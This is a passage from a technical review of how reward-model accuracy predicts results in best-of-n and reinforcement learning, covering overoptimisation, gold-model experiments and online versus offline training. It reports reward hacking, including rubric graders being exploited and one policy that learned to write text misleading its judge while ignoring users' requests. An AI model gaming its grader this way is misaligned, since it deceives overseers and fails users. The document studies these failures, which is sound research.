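A proxy's accuracy depends on how much the answers in each pair differ in quality. In an idealized case, a proxy that judges 75% of random pairs correctly will judge 92% correctly when the answers' qualities differ by two standard deviations, but only 64% when they differ by half a standard deviation. A benchmark made of clear-cut pairs will therefore overstate every proxy's accuracy.

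A proxy's accuracy also depends on who wrote the answers it ranks. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five proxies to guide a policy, the small language model Pythia-2.8B. They used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human labellers, so they knew the right ranking of every pair. The proxy trained only on answers from a public dataset ranked 76% of the dataset's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the policy. By the table's formula, those accuracies give 73% and 27% of a perfect judge's gain. The proxy trained only on the policy's answers ranked 66% of the policy's pairs and 63% of the dataset's correctly, so a developer who tested both proxies on the dataset would have picked the one that was worse at ranking the policy's answers.

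### Accuracy and selection

For best-of-n with a moderate n, accuracy predicts results fairly well. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas, the proxy has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones. They then used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests, mostly in mathematics, coding, reasoning and factual knowledge. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with its average result on these tests.

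A random guess gets 25% on this benchmark, so the scores look low compared with pairwise accuracies. We can convert them roughly by assuming that the correct answer has the same lead over each wrong one and that the Bradley–Terry formula extends to four answers. A score of 50% then corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of 75%, and the 84% scored by the paper's best model to about 94%.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the link in a more controlled way. They trained ten reward models on the same data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model (the stand-in for human labellers), with the other nine as its proxies, which gave 90 combinations. Using an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the policy, they searched either by picking the best of 1,280 answers or by training the policy with reinforcement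 learning without a KL penalty. They then divided the gain from searching with the proxy by the gain from searching with the gold model, which gives the same share as the one predicted in the table above.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak. That seems harsh for correlations of this size, but they also found that proxies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. With one gold model, true quality hardly fell as the search went on, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy. The ideal case rules out any decline, so it can't explain this difference.

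How well a proxy's accuracy predicted best-of-n results also depended on the test prompts. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts. Testing the proxies on the policy's own answers did not consistently improve the predictions. This seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' result, which may be because the two experiments varied different things. Wen and colleagues' proxies differed in how noisy their labels were, which probably hurts accuracy on all kinds of answers alike, while Razin and colleagues' proxies differed in whose answers they had learned from.

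### Training also needs scores that differ

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a proxy that ranks every pair correctly is the best possible, as Razin and colleagues prove. In reinforcement learning, the distances between scores matter too, because training pushes an answer up or down roughly in proportion to its probability multiplied by the gap between its score and the policy's average score.

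Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often. One proxy scores them 1 and 0, so each is 0.5 away from the average. Another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, so each is 0.01 away. Both proxies are perfectly accurate because they rank the good answer higher, but the second pushes the policy 50 times more weakly. Training to convergence with a KL penalty (β = 0.1) multiplies the odds of the good answer by about 22,000 with the first proxy and by 1.2 with the second.

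Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the proxy's scores over the answers the policy gives to a prompt. They proved that the time training needs to achieve a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every answer, that some perfectly accurate proxies train it arbitrarily slowly. Some proxies that misrank almost every pair of answers train it quickly, because they score one good answer much higher than all the others.

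If a proxy's scores are all compressed by the same factor, a developer can undo this by multiplying them by a constant. Razin and colleagues therefore put their proxies on a common scale before comparing them, so that the variance reflected how well each proxy separated the answers this particular policy tends to give. They then added a sixth proxy, made by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. It was perfectly accurate but had a reward variance of 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five, and it improved the policy much more slowly. After one pass through the training prompts, the true gain had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers.

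The negative figure comes from a short run with only six proxies, one built to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't show that accuracy does harm. When training ran longer, true quality levelled off sooner with an imperfect proxy than with ArmoRM's own scores, and could start to fall. For the same true quality, the more accurate proxies usually moved the policy less from its starting point. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training with it raised its own scores the most but not true quality. The best reward model also depended on the policy.

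*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which proxy errors matter in this kind of training. If the proxy misjudges an answer but still scores it below the policy's current average, the error is mostly harmless, because training will usually push that answer down anyway. An error can even help. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1, and the policy initially gave the mediocre answer more often than the best one. When trained on these true values, the policy settled on the mediocre answer and stayed there for a long time. When the proxy wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the policy went straight to the best one.

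According to another of their theorems, errors on answers that the policy rarely gives are also harmless, but only for a limited time. The longer the training, the rarer these answers have to be, with the allowed probability shrinking exponentially. The theorem is therefore consistent with the damage that rare, overrated answers do in a long search.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to design an accuracy measure that ignores a misranked pair if the worse answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the judge. The new measure usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

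Malik and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with 17 of their reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark all brought the policy to roughly 60. The main exceptions were reward models built from a different model than the policy was, or trained on prompts unlike those used in the reinforcement learning. Some of these gave poor results despite top benchmark scores.

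### Predicting what people will prefer

All of these experiments measured the outcome with a reward model or a set of benchmark tests. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the outcome instead. They used each of nine popular reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of 8,000 prompts, the reward model ranked 16 answers, and its top answer was paired with another chosen at random for DPO training. They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts, and collected 12,190 votes.

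The best of the nine finished 38 points above the untrained model on the site's rating scale, equivalent to winning about 55% of votes against it. Four finished slightly below the untrained model, though by less than the margin of error. All nine reward models had done well on the original RewardBench, so a good benchmark score did not guarantee any improvement.

Frick and colleagues compared these results with a long list of measurements that needed no training. The best predictor was plain pairwise accuracy on 16,038 earlier votes from the same website. A reward model's ability to put 20 well-known chatbots in the right overall order was almost useless as a predictor, and scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their own evaluation and the results, rising to 0.80 when they gave most weight to the categories of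 prompt where a reward model was weakest, perhaps because training exploits any weak area. With nine models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked the best predictors after seeing the results.

Some newer proxies, called generative reward models, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. For these models, *R-Align* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy on three benchmarks and results after training. A stricter score that also depends on whether the written reasons are sound had a correlation of 0.95 on one of the benchmarks. The comparison included the paper's own models, which probably favours the stricter score.

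| Study | Proxies | Search | Correlation between accuracy and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-1,280 | 0.75 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO on pairs picked by rank | 0.77 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Reinforcement learning | 0.61 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
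| *R-Align* | Generative models | RLHF | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning, one pass | −0.28 |

Accuracy predicts results better for the searches in the top three rows, which use only the order of the proxy's scores, than for the rest, as one would expect from Razin and colleagues' theory. But the studies also differ in other ways. Some of the figures are rank correlations and others are ordinary correlations. Correlations also tend to be higher when the proxies range from very bad to very good, as Malik and colleagues' 113 probably did.

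### Accuracy at the top of the ranking

Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter in a long search. Such a search takes most of its winners from the proxy's top 1% of answers, but only about 2% of random pairs include one of those answers. If the proxy got all of these pairs wrong, its accuracy would drop by only about two percentage points. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations with larger errors on bad answers, quality fell although the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly. By the table's formula, a proxy with that accuracy should deliver 86% of a perfect judge's gain at any n.

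Gui and colleagues' audit used Frick and colleagues' public data to test proxies for tail calibration, meaning whether the answers a proxy ranks highest are better than average. In coding, the only area with failures, the top four of 32 answers were correct less often than average for six of the 13 proxies. With one of these six, best-of-n correctness peaked at n = 2. With three others, every n above one was worse than picking at random, and by n = 32 correctness had fallen by between 8 and 17 percentage points.

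Pairwise accuracy predicted almost as well as tail calibration whether a limit on n would help. When Gui and colleagues compared a random case where a limit helped with one where it didn't, the first was rated riskier 98% of the time using tail calibration and 97% of the time using pairwise accuracy. The spread of the scores, which a developer can measure without any labels, didn't help distinguish the cases.

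Accuracy worked so well here because Gui and colleagues measured it separately for each task. InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, two of the three proxies that did harm from the start, ranked only 44% and 49% of coding pairs correctly in Frick and colleagues' tests, which is worse than guessing. Their averages over five kinds of task were 60% and 61%, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the problem. Tail calibration should have a bigger advantage in searches much longer than 32 answers, where the top of the ranking matters more, but measuring it there takes many more checked answers.

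### How often people agree with each other

Many accuracy figures measure agreement with a single person's choice, and people often disagree. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) reports 81% agreement between people, excluding ties. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers.

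It is tempting to treat such a rate as the highest accuracy a proxy can reach. But a proxy that always preferred the truly better answer would agree with a labeller more often than a second labeller does, because only one of the two would be making mistakes. The ideal case can be extended to estimate by how much. Suppose each labeller perceives an answer's quality with an independent normal error, so that perceived and true quality have correlation λ. Then

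agreement between two labellers = 1/2 + arcsin(λ²)/π

agreement between proxy and labeller = 1/2 + arcsin(ρλ)/π

| Agreement between two labellers | Agreement of a perfect proxy with one labeller | Share of the perfect gain if one labeller picked the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 72% | 63% |
| 73% | 80% | 81% |
| 81% | 86% | 91% |

The two formulas give the same result when ρ = λ, so a proxy that agrees with labellers as often as they agree with each other is about as good at picking winners as one labeller. The InstructGPT reward model, for example, predicted the choices of the labellers it had learned from about 72% of the time, almost exactly their rate of agreement with each other. The first table would put its gain at about 65% of a perfect judge's, but allowing for the labellers' own errors raises this to about 80%.

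The best reward model in Frick and colleagues' experiment agreed with 67% of the earlier website votes. Taken at face value, this means a search using it would get half of the possible gain. If two visitors judging the same pair of answers would agree 73% of the time, the share rises to about 61%. Nobody can measure that agreement from the votes, because only the person who wrote the prompt voted on each pair.

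Matching human agreement doesn't make a proxy as safe as a human labeller. Two labellers make partly different mistakes, so a second can correct the first. A proxy makes the same mistake every time it sees the same kind of answer, and the search selects for those answers. The calculation also assumes that the labellers' errors are independent. If most labellers overrate long answers, they will agree with each other about them, and a proxy that learned to do the same will look more accurate than it is. When people disagree because they want different things, there may be no single true quality for a proxy to predict.

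The limit also doesn't apply to benchmarks whose answers can be checked as right or wrong, such as Frick and colleagues' coding and mathematics tests. A proxy can in principle score 100% on these, and disagreement between people can't explain a low score.

### Whether one threshold can work

The only threshold that holds in general is 50% pairwise accuracy. Suppose that answers are either right or wrong, and the search picks one of two. The choice matters only when one is right and the other wrong. A random pick from such a pair is right half the time, so best-of-two helps if the proxy's accuracy on these pairs is above 50% and does harm if it is below. This threshold is low, but some widely used proxies missed it on coding, and Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

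An accuracy threshold above 50% makes sense only for a particular search. Someone choosing among 16 answers could reasonably require 75% if they would be satisfied with about 70% of the possible gain. They would have to measure accuracy on the policy's own answers to the kind of prompt they care about, and lower the requirement if the test labels come from people who often disagree. If labellers agree 73% of the time, a proxy that is truly 75% accurate will match a single labeller's choice only about 70% of the time.

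The test also needs to be large enough. With 400 comparisons, if the measured accuracy is 60%, the true accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 65%, which corresponds to between 16% and 45% of a perfect judge's gain.

Even 83% accuracy may be too low for a search through thousands of answers if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores, unless the method discounts doubtful scores, as pessimistic selection does. For reinforcement learning, a developer also has to check that the proxy separates the policy's answers clearly enough to train on. If it does, Malik and colleagues' results suggest that accuracy beyond a moderate level may bring little benefit, at least in a short run with a proxy built from the same model as the policy.

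## Simulated labellers: what happens as the search is pushed further

Since a preference model's accuracy alone doesn't show when a longer search starts to do harm, researchers have to measure the true quality of the search's answers at every stage. This takes far more judgements than people can usually supply, so most experiments replace human labellers with a gold model, a second preference model whose scores count as the truth.

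### The gold-model design

The base policy writes pairs of answers, and the gold model marks whichever it scores higher as preferred. The researchers train smaller proxies on these labels, then search for answers that one of the proxies scores highly. The gold model scores the selected answers to show how true quality changes as the proxy's score rises.

A recent experiment by Aouad and colleagues shows roughly how many labels this takes. They trained their proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, which would take people two to three years to label at the Skywork annotators' pace. They tested the proxies against the gold model's scores for 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, or about a million scores.

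A pool like this gives the results for every n at once, using a method described in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Rank the N answers in the pool by proxy score. If we draw n of them at random, the chance that the winner is the answer in kth place from the bottom is

C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the gold scores by these chances gives the average quality of best-of-n. The method needs a true score for every answer with a real chance of winning, all on one scale, and people struggle to give such scores.

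The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a proxy to capture fully.

The design leaves out any gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention, for example, labellers who pick an answer that only appears to do what they intended. The design can also leave out disagreement, because if the gold model always picks the higher-scoring answer, its labels never conflict.

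Leaving out disagreement between labellers can change the results. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as a simulated labeller. It agreed with people 65% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (66%), but its results on overoptimisation could differ qualitatively from those with human feedback. When they instead used a pool of 13 simulated labellers and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, they reproduced the overoptimisation seen with human feedback.

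### The gold score rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues introduced the design in 2022. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They used the gold model to label 100,000 comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They then searched against each proxy with best-of-n and reinforcement learning, mostly using a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and no KL penalty.

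With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the search went on. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the average gain in gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β to the data for each method and proxy. In both formulas, the α term produces the improvement and the β term produces the eventual decline. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

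Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran a search up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well. They found no formula that predicted the proxy scores equally well.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48 (zero is the base policy's average). Best-of-100 returned an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and best-of-30,000 returned one about a pothole (0.55).

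### Where the peak lies

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance at the peak and so four times the KL divergence.

Suppose, for illustration, that two proxies both have α = 0.6, but the first has β = 0.12 and the second, which is less robust, has β = 0.20. The first proxy's peak is at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), which best-of-n reaches at about n = 1,400. The second's is at d = 1.5 (2.25 nats), which takes only about 25 samples.

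| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain with β = 0.12 | Gain with β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

With the first proxy, the choice of n hardly matters. Best-of-16 gets 79% of the largest possible gain, and best-of-60,000 still gets 93%. With the second proxy, the gain disappears by about n = 22,000, and a longer search gives worse answers than the base policy.

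For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gain is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance.

Reinforcement learning can overshoot the peak much more easily than best-of-n. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. By their formula, a run about 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose the whole gain. With the first proxy in the table, best-of-n would have to go from 1,400 samples to about 200 billion to lose its whole gain.

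OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats of KL before true quality began to fall. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL, the curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

### The size of the proxy, the data and the policy

Larger proxies were more robust. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted proxies of every size, so only β changed with size.

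More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With less, proxies did not do noticeably better than chance. Repeating the same data barely helped. Random guessing would give a loss of 0.693 on held-out comparisons. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and training on them four times reduced it to 0.684, whereas training once on 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies didn't pass the threshold with less data. This contradicted other results at OpenAI, so they thought it might be peculiar to their setup.

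They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from the search. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, even though a more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much larger policies.

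Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

### How the peak grows with more comparisons

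Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues studied the peak itself with much newer models. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on the test prompts and recorded the highest average gold score. They then tested four formulas for how this peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explained for the smallest proxy.

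| Peak gain grows in line with | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 99.2% |
| log M | 99.0% |
| √M | 80.3% |
| M | 57.1% |

The results clearly rule out the last two formulas, but they can't separate the first two for this proxy because the two curves have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If we make the curves meet at both ends of this range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies, √(log M), the form the paper's theorem predicts, fitted significantly better than log M.

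The choice of formula makes only a modest difference in practice. Increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 300,000 to 30 million, would add 59% of the rise seen in the experiment if improvement follows √(log M), and 74% if it follows log M.

The trend also held with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of them. With these labels, √(log M) explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and log M explained 95.4%.

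The smallest training set had only 600 comparisons, yet the fit was good, with no sign of a threshold near 2,000. This may be because the newer proxies had learned more from their original training on text.

A developer may not get the same gains from extra data. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest training set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may come partly from more varied prompts, and extra comparisons on the same prompts might help less. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model's scores to find the best n, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

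They imitated reinforcement learning without training a policy, by reweighting the 8,192 answers according to the exact solution for KL-penalised training. The peaks followed the same trend, but real training can move a policy towards answers that would never appear in such a pool.

### Overoptimisation without a separate proxy

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the decline still occurs when the policy is trained directly on the old comparisons, without a separate proxy. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC. They then used GPT-4 to measure how often each model's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

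As the models moved further from the base policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, win rates peaked after only a quarter of the data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest declined less, and hardly at all with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they had found for best-of-n. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls than they are for any particular formula.

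Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to answers that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the base policy gives the first two equally often, and the data contain two conflicting comparisons of them. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of these two answers' probabilities, and it is lowest when the probabilities are equal. The loss is therefore the same for a policy that gives each of them half the time as for one that gives each of them 1% of the time and the third answer 98% of the time, although the third answer never appears in the data.

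In a small artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences not in the data. A separate proxy can overrate unfamiliar answers, whereas DPO can make them more likely without scoring them.

### The same curve with a rubric

Many developers now train policies using a list of criteria for each prompt, called a rubric. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. A policy can exploit this scorer's errors just as it can exploit a preference model's, even though the scorer was not trained on human comparisons of answers.

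Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on medical prompts, using GPT-4o mini to check its answers against the rubric criteria. Every 20 training steps, they tested Qwen3-8B on HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 medical prompts with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the test answers. The stronger model cost about 20 times as much, so the researchers could afford it only for testing.

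Both scores rose at first. At about step 240, the stronger model's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising to 72%. In a second experiment on science questions, the stronger model's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer reached the length limit.

Yang and colleagues point out that a grader with a constant bias would shift the whole curve up or down but couldn't make it fall. A grader whose errors change as the policy changes could make it fall, so they also rely on the answers getting visibly worse. They ran almost every setting only once.

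A better scorer during training can prevent much of this. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked two scorers against a panel of three leading models from different developers. They measured the share of the policy's newly satisfied criteria, as judged by its scorer, that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the scorer on medical prompts, this share grew from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

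### When the gold model is wrong too

All of these experiments measure quality with another model, which can also be wrong. In Gao and colleagues' riddle, the gold model scored the answer about a pothole above the correct answer, "A sponge". Random mistakes like this would mostly average out over many prompts. Mistakes that the proxy shares are more serious, because the search will favour answers that both models overrate, and these will look like improvements under the gold score.

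Gao and colleagues warned that their results might not carry over to people because of similarities between their reward models. Their proxies and gold model all had the GPT-3 architecture. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different model families, which should partly help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. This was more common for models with the same developer or architecture, but also for more accurate models, so a stronger gold model may not be more independent of the proxies.

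Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a decision model, another type of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the errors that the decision model made with confidence. Some of this overlap may be due to disagreement among the human raters, whose labels defined the errors.

The judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel came from three developers but used the same rubrics as the scorer. Even when the policy was trained with the stronger scorer, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the base policy. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so no grader that followed them would have detected the decline.

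*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest failure of a gold model. The gold model was GPT-OSS-120B, and the proxies had up to 14 billion parameters. With proxies that gave a score straight away, the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

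Liu and colleagues also trained proxies to reason before scoring, using the gold model's written reasoning as examples. With these proxies, the gold score kept rising. But when the researchers read more than 100 of one policy's answers, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that misled the gold model into giving high scores. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, preferred the same policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. When the researchers left out the gold model's reasoning, the gold score declined as usual, so the proxies had probably learned some of the gold model's weaknesses from that reasoning.

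Shared errors can therefore make a search look safe for longer than it is. Suppose the table's β = 0.12 column shows the gold model's scores and the β = 0.20 column shows the scores people would give the same answers. A researcher who trusted the gold model would recommend searching through 1,400 candidates for a gain of 0.75. By people's scores, the gain would be only 0.25, and the best of 25 candidates would have been better.

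## Simulated labellers: frozen proxies, refreshed proxies and live labels

In most gold-model experiments, the proxy stays frozen throughout the search. Simulated labellers also make it affordable to compare a frozen proxy with a refreshed one, with live labels, and with using only the old comparisons.

### Why a frozen proxy should not help

A frozen proxy labels new answers without any new information from humans. Computation on data can't add information about whatever produced the data (the data-processing inequality). Training a proxy may therefore lose some of what the labellers revealed, and using the proxy to label new answers can't recover it.

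Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, in an ideal case, training a proxy and then a policy against it gives the same policy as training directly on the comparisons with a method like DPO. The proof assumes perfect optimisation and that proxies and policies can express the same set of scores. As in the derivation of DPO, every policy implies a score for each answer. If the best-fitting proxy gives the scores implied by some policy, that policy also does best against the proxy. The second assumption is plausible because developers usually build both models from the same language model.

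In practice, training against a proxy usually works better. Xiong and colleagues hypothesise that judging generalises better than writing, which would explain this. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a maze. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires choosing the right turn at every junction.

### Five explanations put to the test

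In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this gap and tried to explain it. They use "offline" to mean training only on the old comparisons, and "online" to mean training on the policy's current answers, labelled by a frozen proxy.

An 11-billion-parameter gold model relabelled four public datasets: summary comparisons, Chatbot Arena votes, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The offline policy was trained directly on these labels. For the online policy, a 770-million-parameter proxy was trained on the same labels and then labelled pairs of the policy's answers. Both policies had 770 million parameters and used the IPO loss.

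At equal KL divergence, the online policy generally beat a fixed reference policy more often than the offline policy did, as judged by the gold model. Its best result was also higher on all four datasets, most clearly on summaries and helpfulness. With both methods, quality rose and then fell. The researchers tried many training settings for the offline policy but only one for the online policy, so the comparison should have favoured offline training.

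One possible explanation is that the online policy is trained on a wider range of answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the Chatbot Arena data. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from exactly the current policy.

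A policy seems to learn most from comparisons of answers it might currently give. When the researchers used pairs written by the finished online policy and labelled by the gold model, a policy starting from the base model barely improved. Pairs with at least one answer from the base policy worked better, even though the answers were worse. These results count against another explanation, that the old answers are not good enough.

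The third explanation concerns accuracy. A policy can also judge answers, by ranking them according to how much training has raised the probability of each. The proxy judged better than the policies did, which fits the idea that judging is easier to learn than writing. However, the offline policies that ranked the old comparisons more accurately did not write better answers. The online policies wrote better answers but ranked the old comparisons correctly only about half the time or less.

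Increasing the policy's size, up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly. A loss that trained the policy only to imitate the preferred answer in each pair removed the gap on the Chatbot Arena data but not elsewhere. With this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training.

This last result suggests that the order matters partly because IPO and DPO can shift probability to answers that nobody compared, as in Rafailov and colleagues' example. In Tang and colleagues' offline runs, the preferred answers became much less probable, but this doesn't show where the probability went. Online training corrects such shifts because answers that gain probability soon appear among the policy's samples, where the proxy can rate them lower.

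A policy may also be unable to move in one step to the answers that the proxy scores highest. Xiong and colleagues consider a policy whose average answer scores about one point below the best. With a KL weight of 0.1, rejection sampling from the base policy to match the target distribution defined by the proxy would keep only about one answer in 22,000. If the policy moves towards the same target in 11 stages, it can keep more than a third of its samples at each stage.

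### Is judging easier than writing?

Tang and colleagues' results leave it unclear why a policy should benefit from training on its own answers when the labels add no new information. Swamy and colleagues studied this question by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. People provided the comparisons, and GPT-4o judged the results.

For each prompt, the policy wrote 25 summaries, the frozen proxy ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a training pair for DPO. The offline version trained on the old comparisons with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps. The proxy version's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, both with all the comparisons and with only a fraction of them. Even a policy already trained on the old comparisons improved when it trained on its own summaries, labelled by a proxy fitted to those same comparisons.

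To test whether this was only due to more training data, Swamy and colleagues almost tripled the number of pairs by having the proxy label summaries of further posts, which barely helped. They also replaced the old comparisons with pairs written by the base policy and labelled by GPT-4o. Proxy labels on the base policy's summaries were then about as useful as the original labels, because both covered the same kind of text. A further round starting from the offline-trained policy still improved results. The frozen proxy was therefore useful in this experiment only once the policy had moved away from the answers in the comparisons.

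They then fitted three kinds of judge to the same comparisons: an ordinary proxy, a policy whose log-probabilities served as scores, and a policy trained with DPO. The ordinary proxy was the most accurate on held-out comparisons and the DPO policy the least. Their best-of-n results followed the same order as n grew. A proxy much smaller than the policy worked almost as well in best-of-n as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a very capable model.

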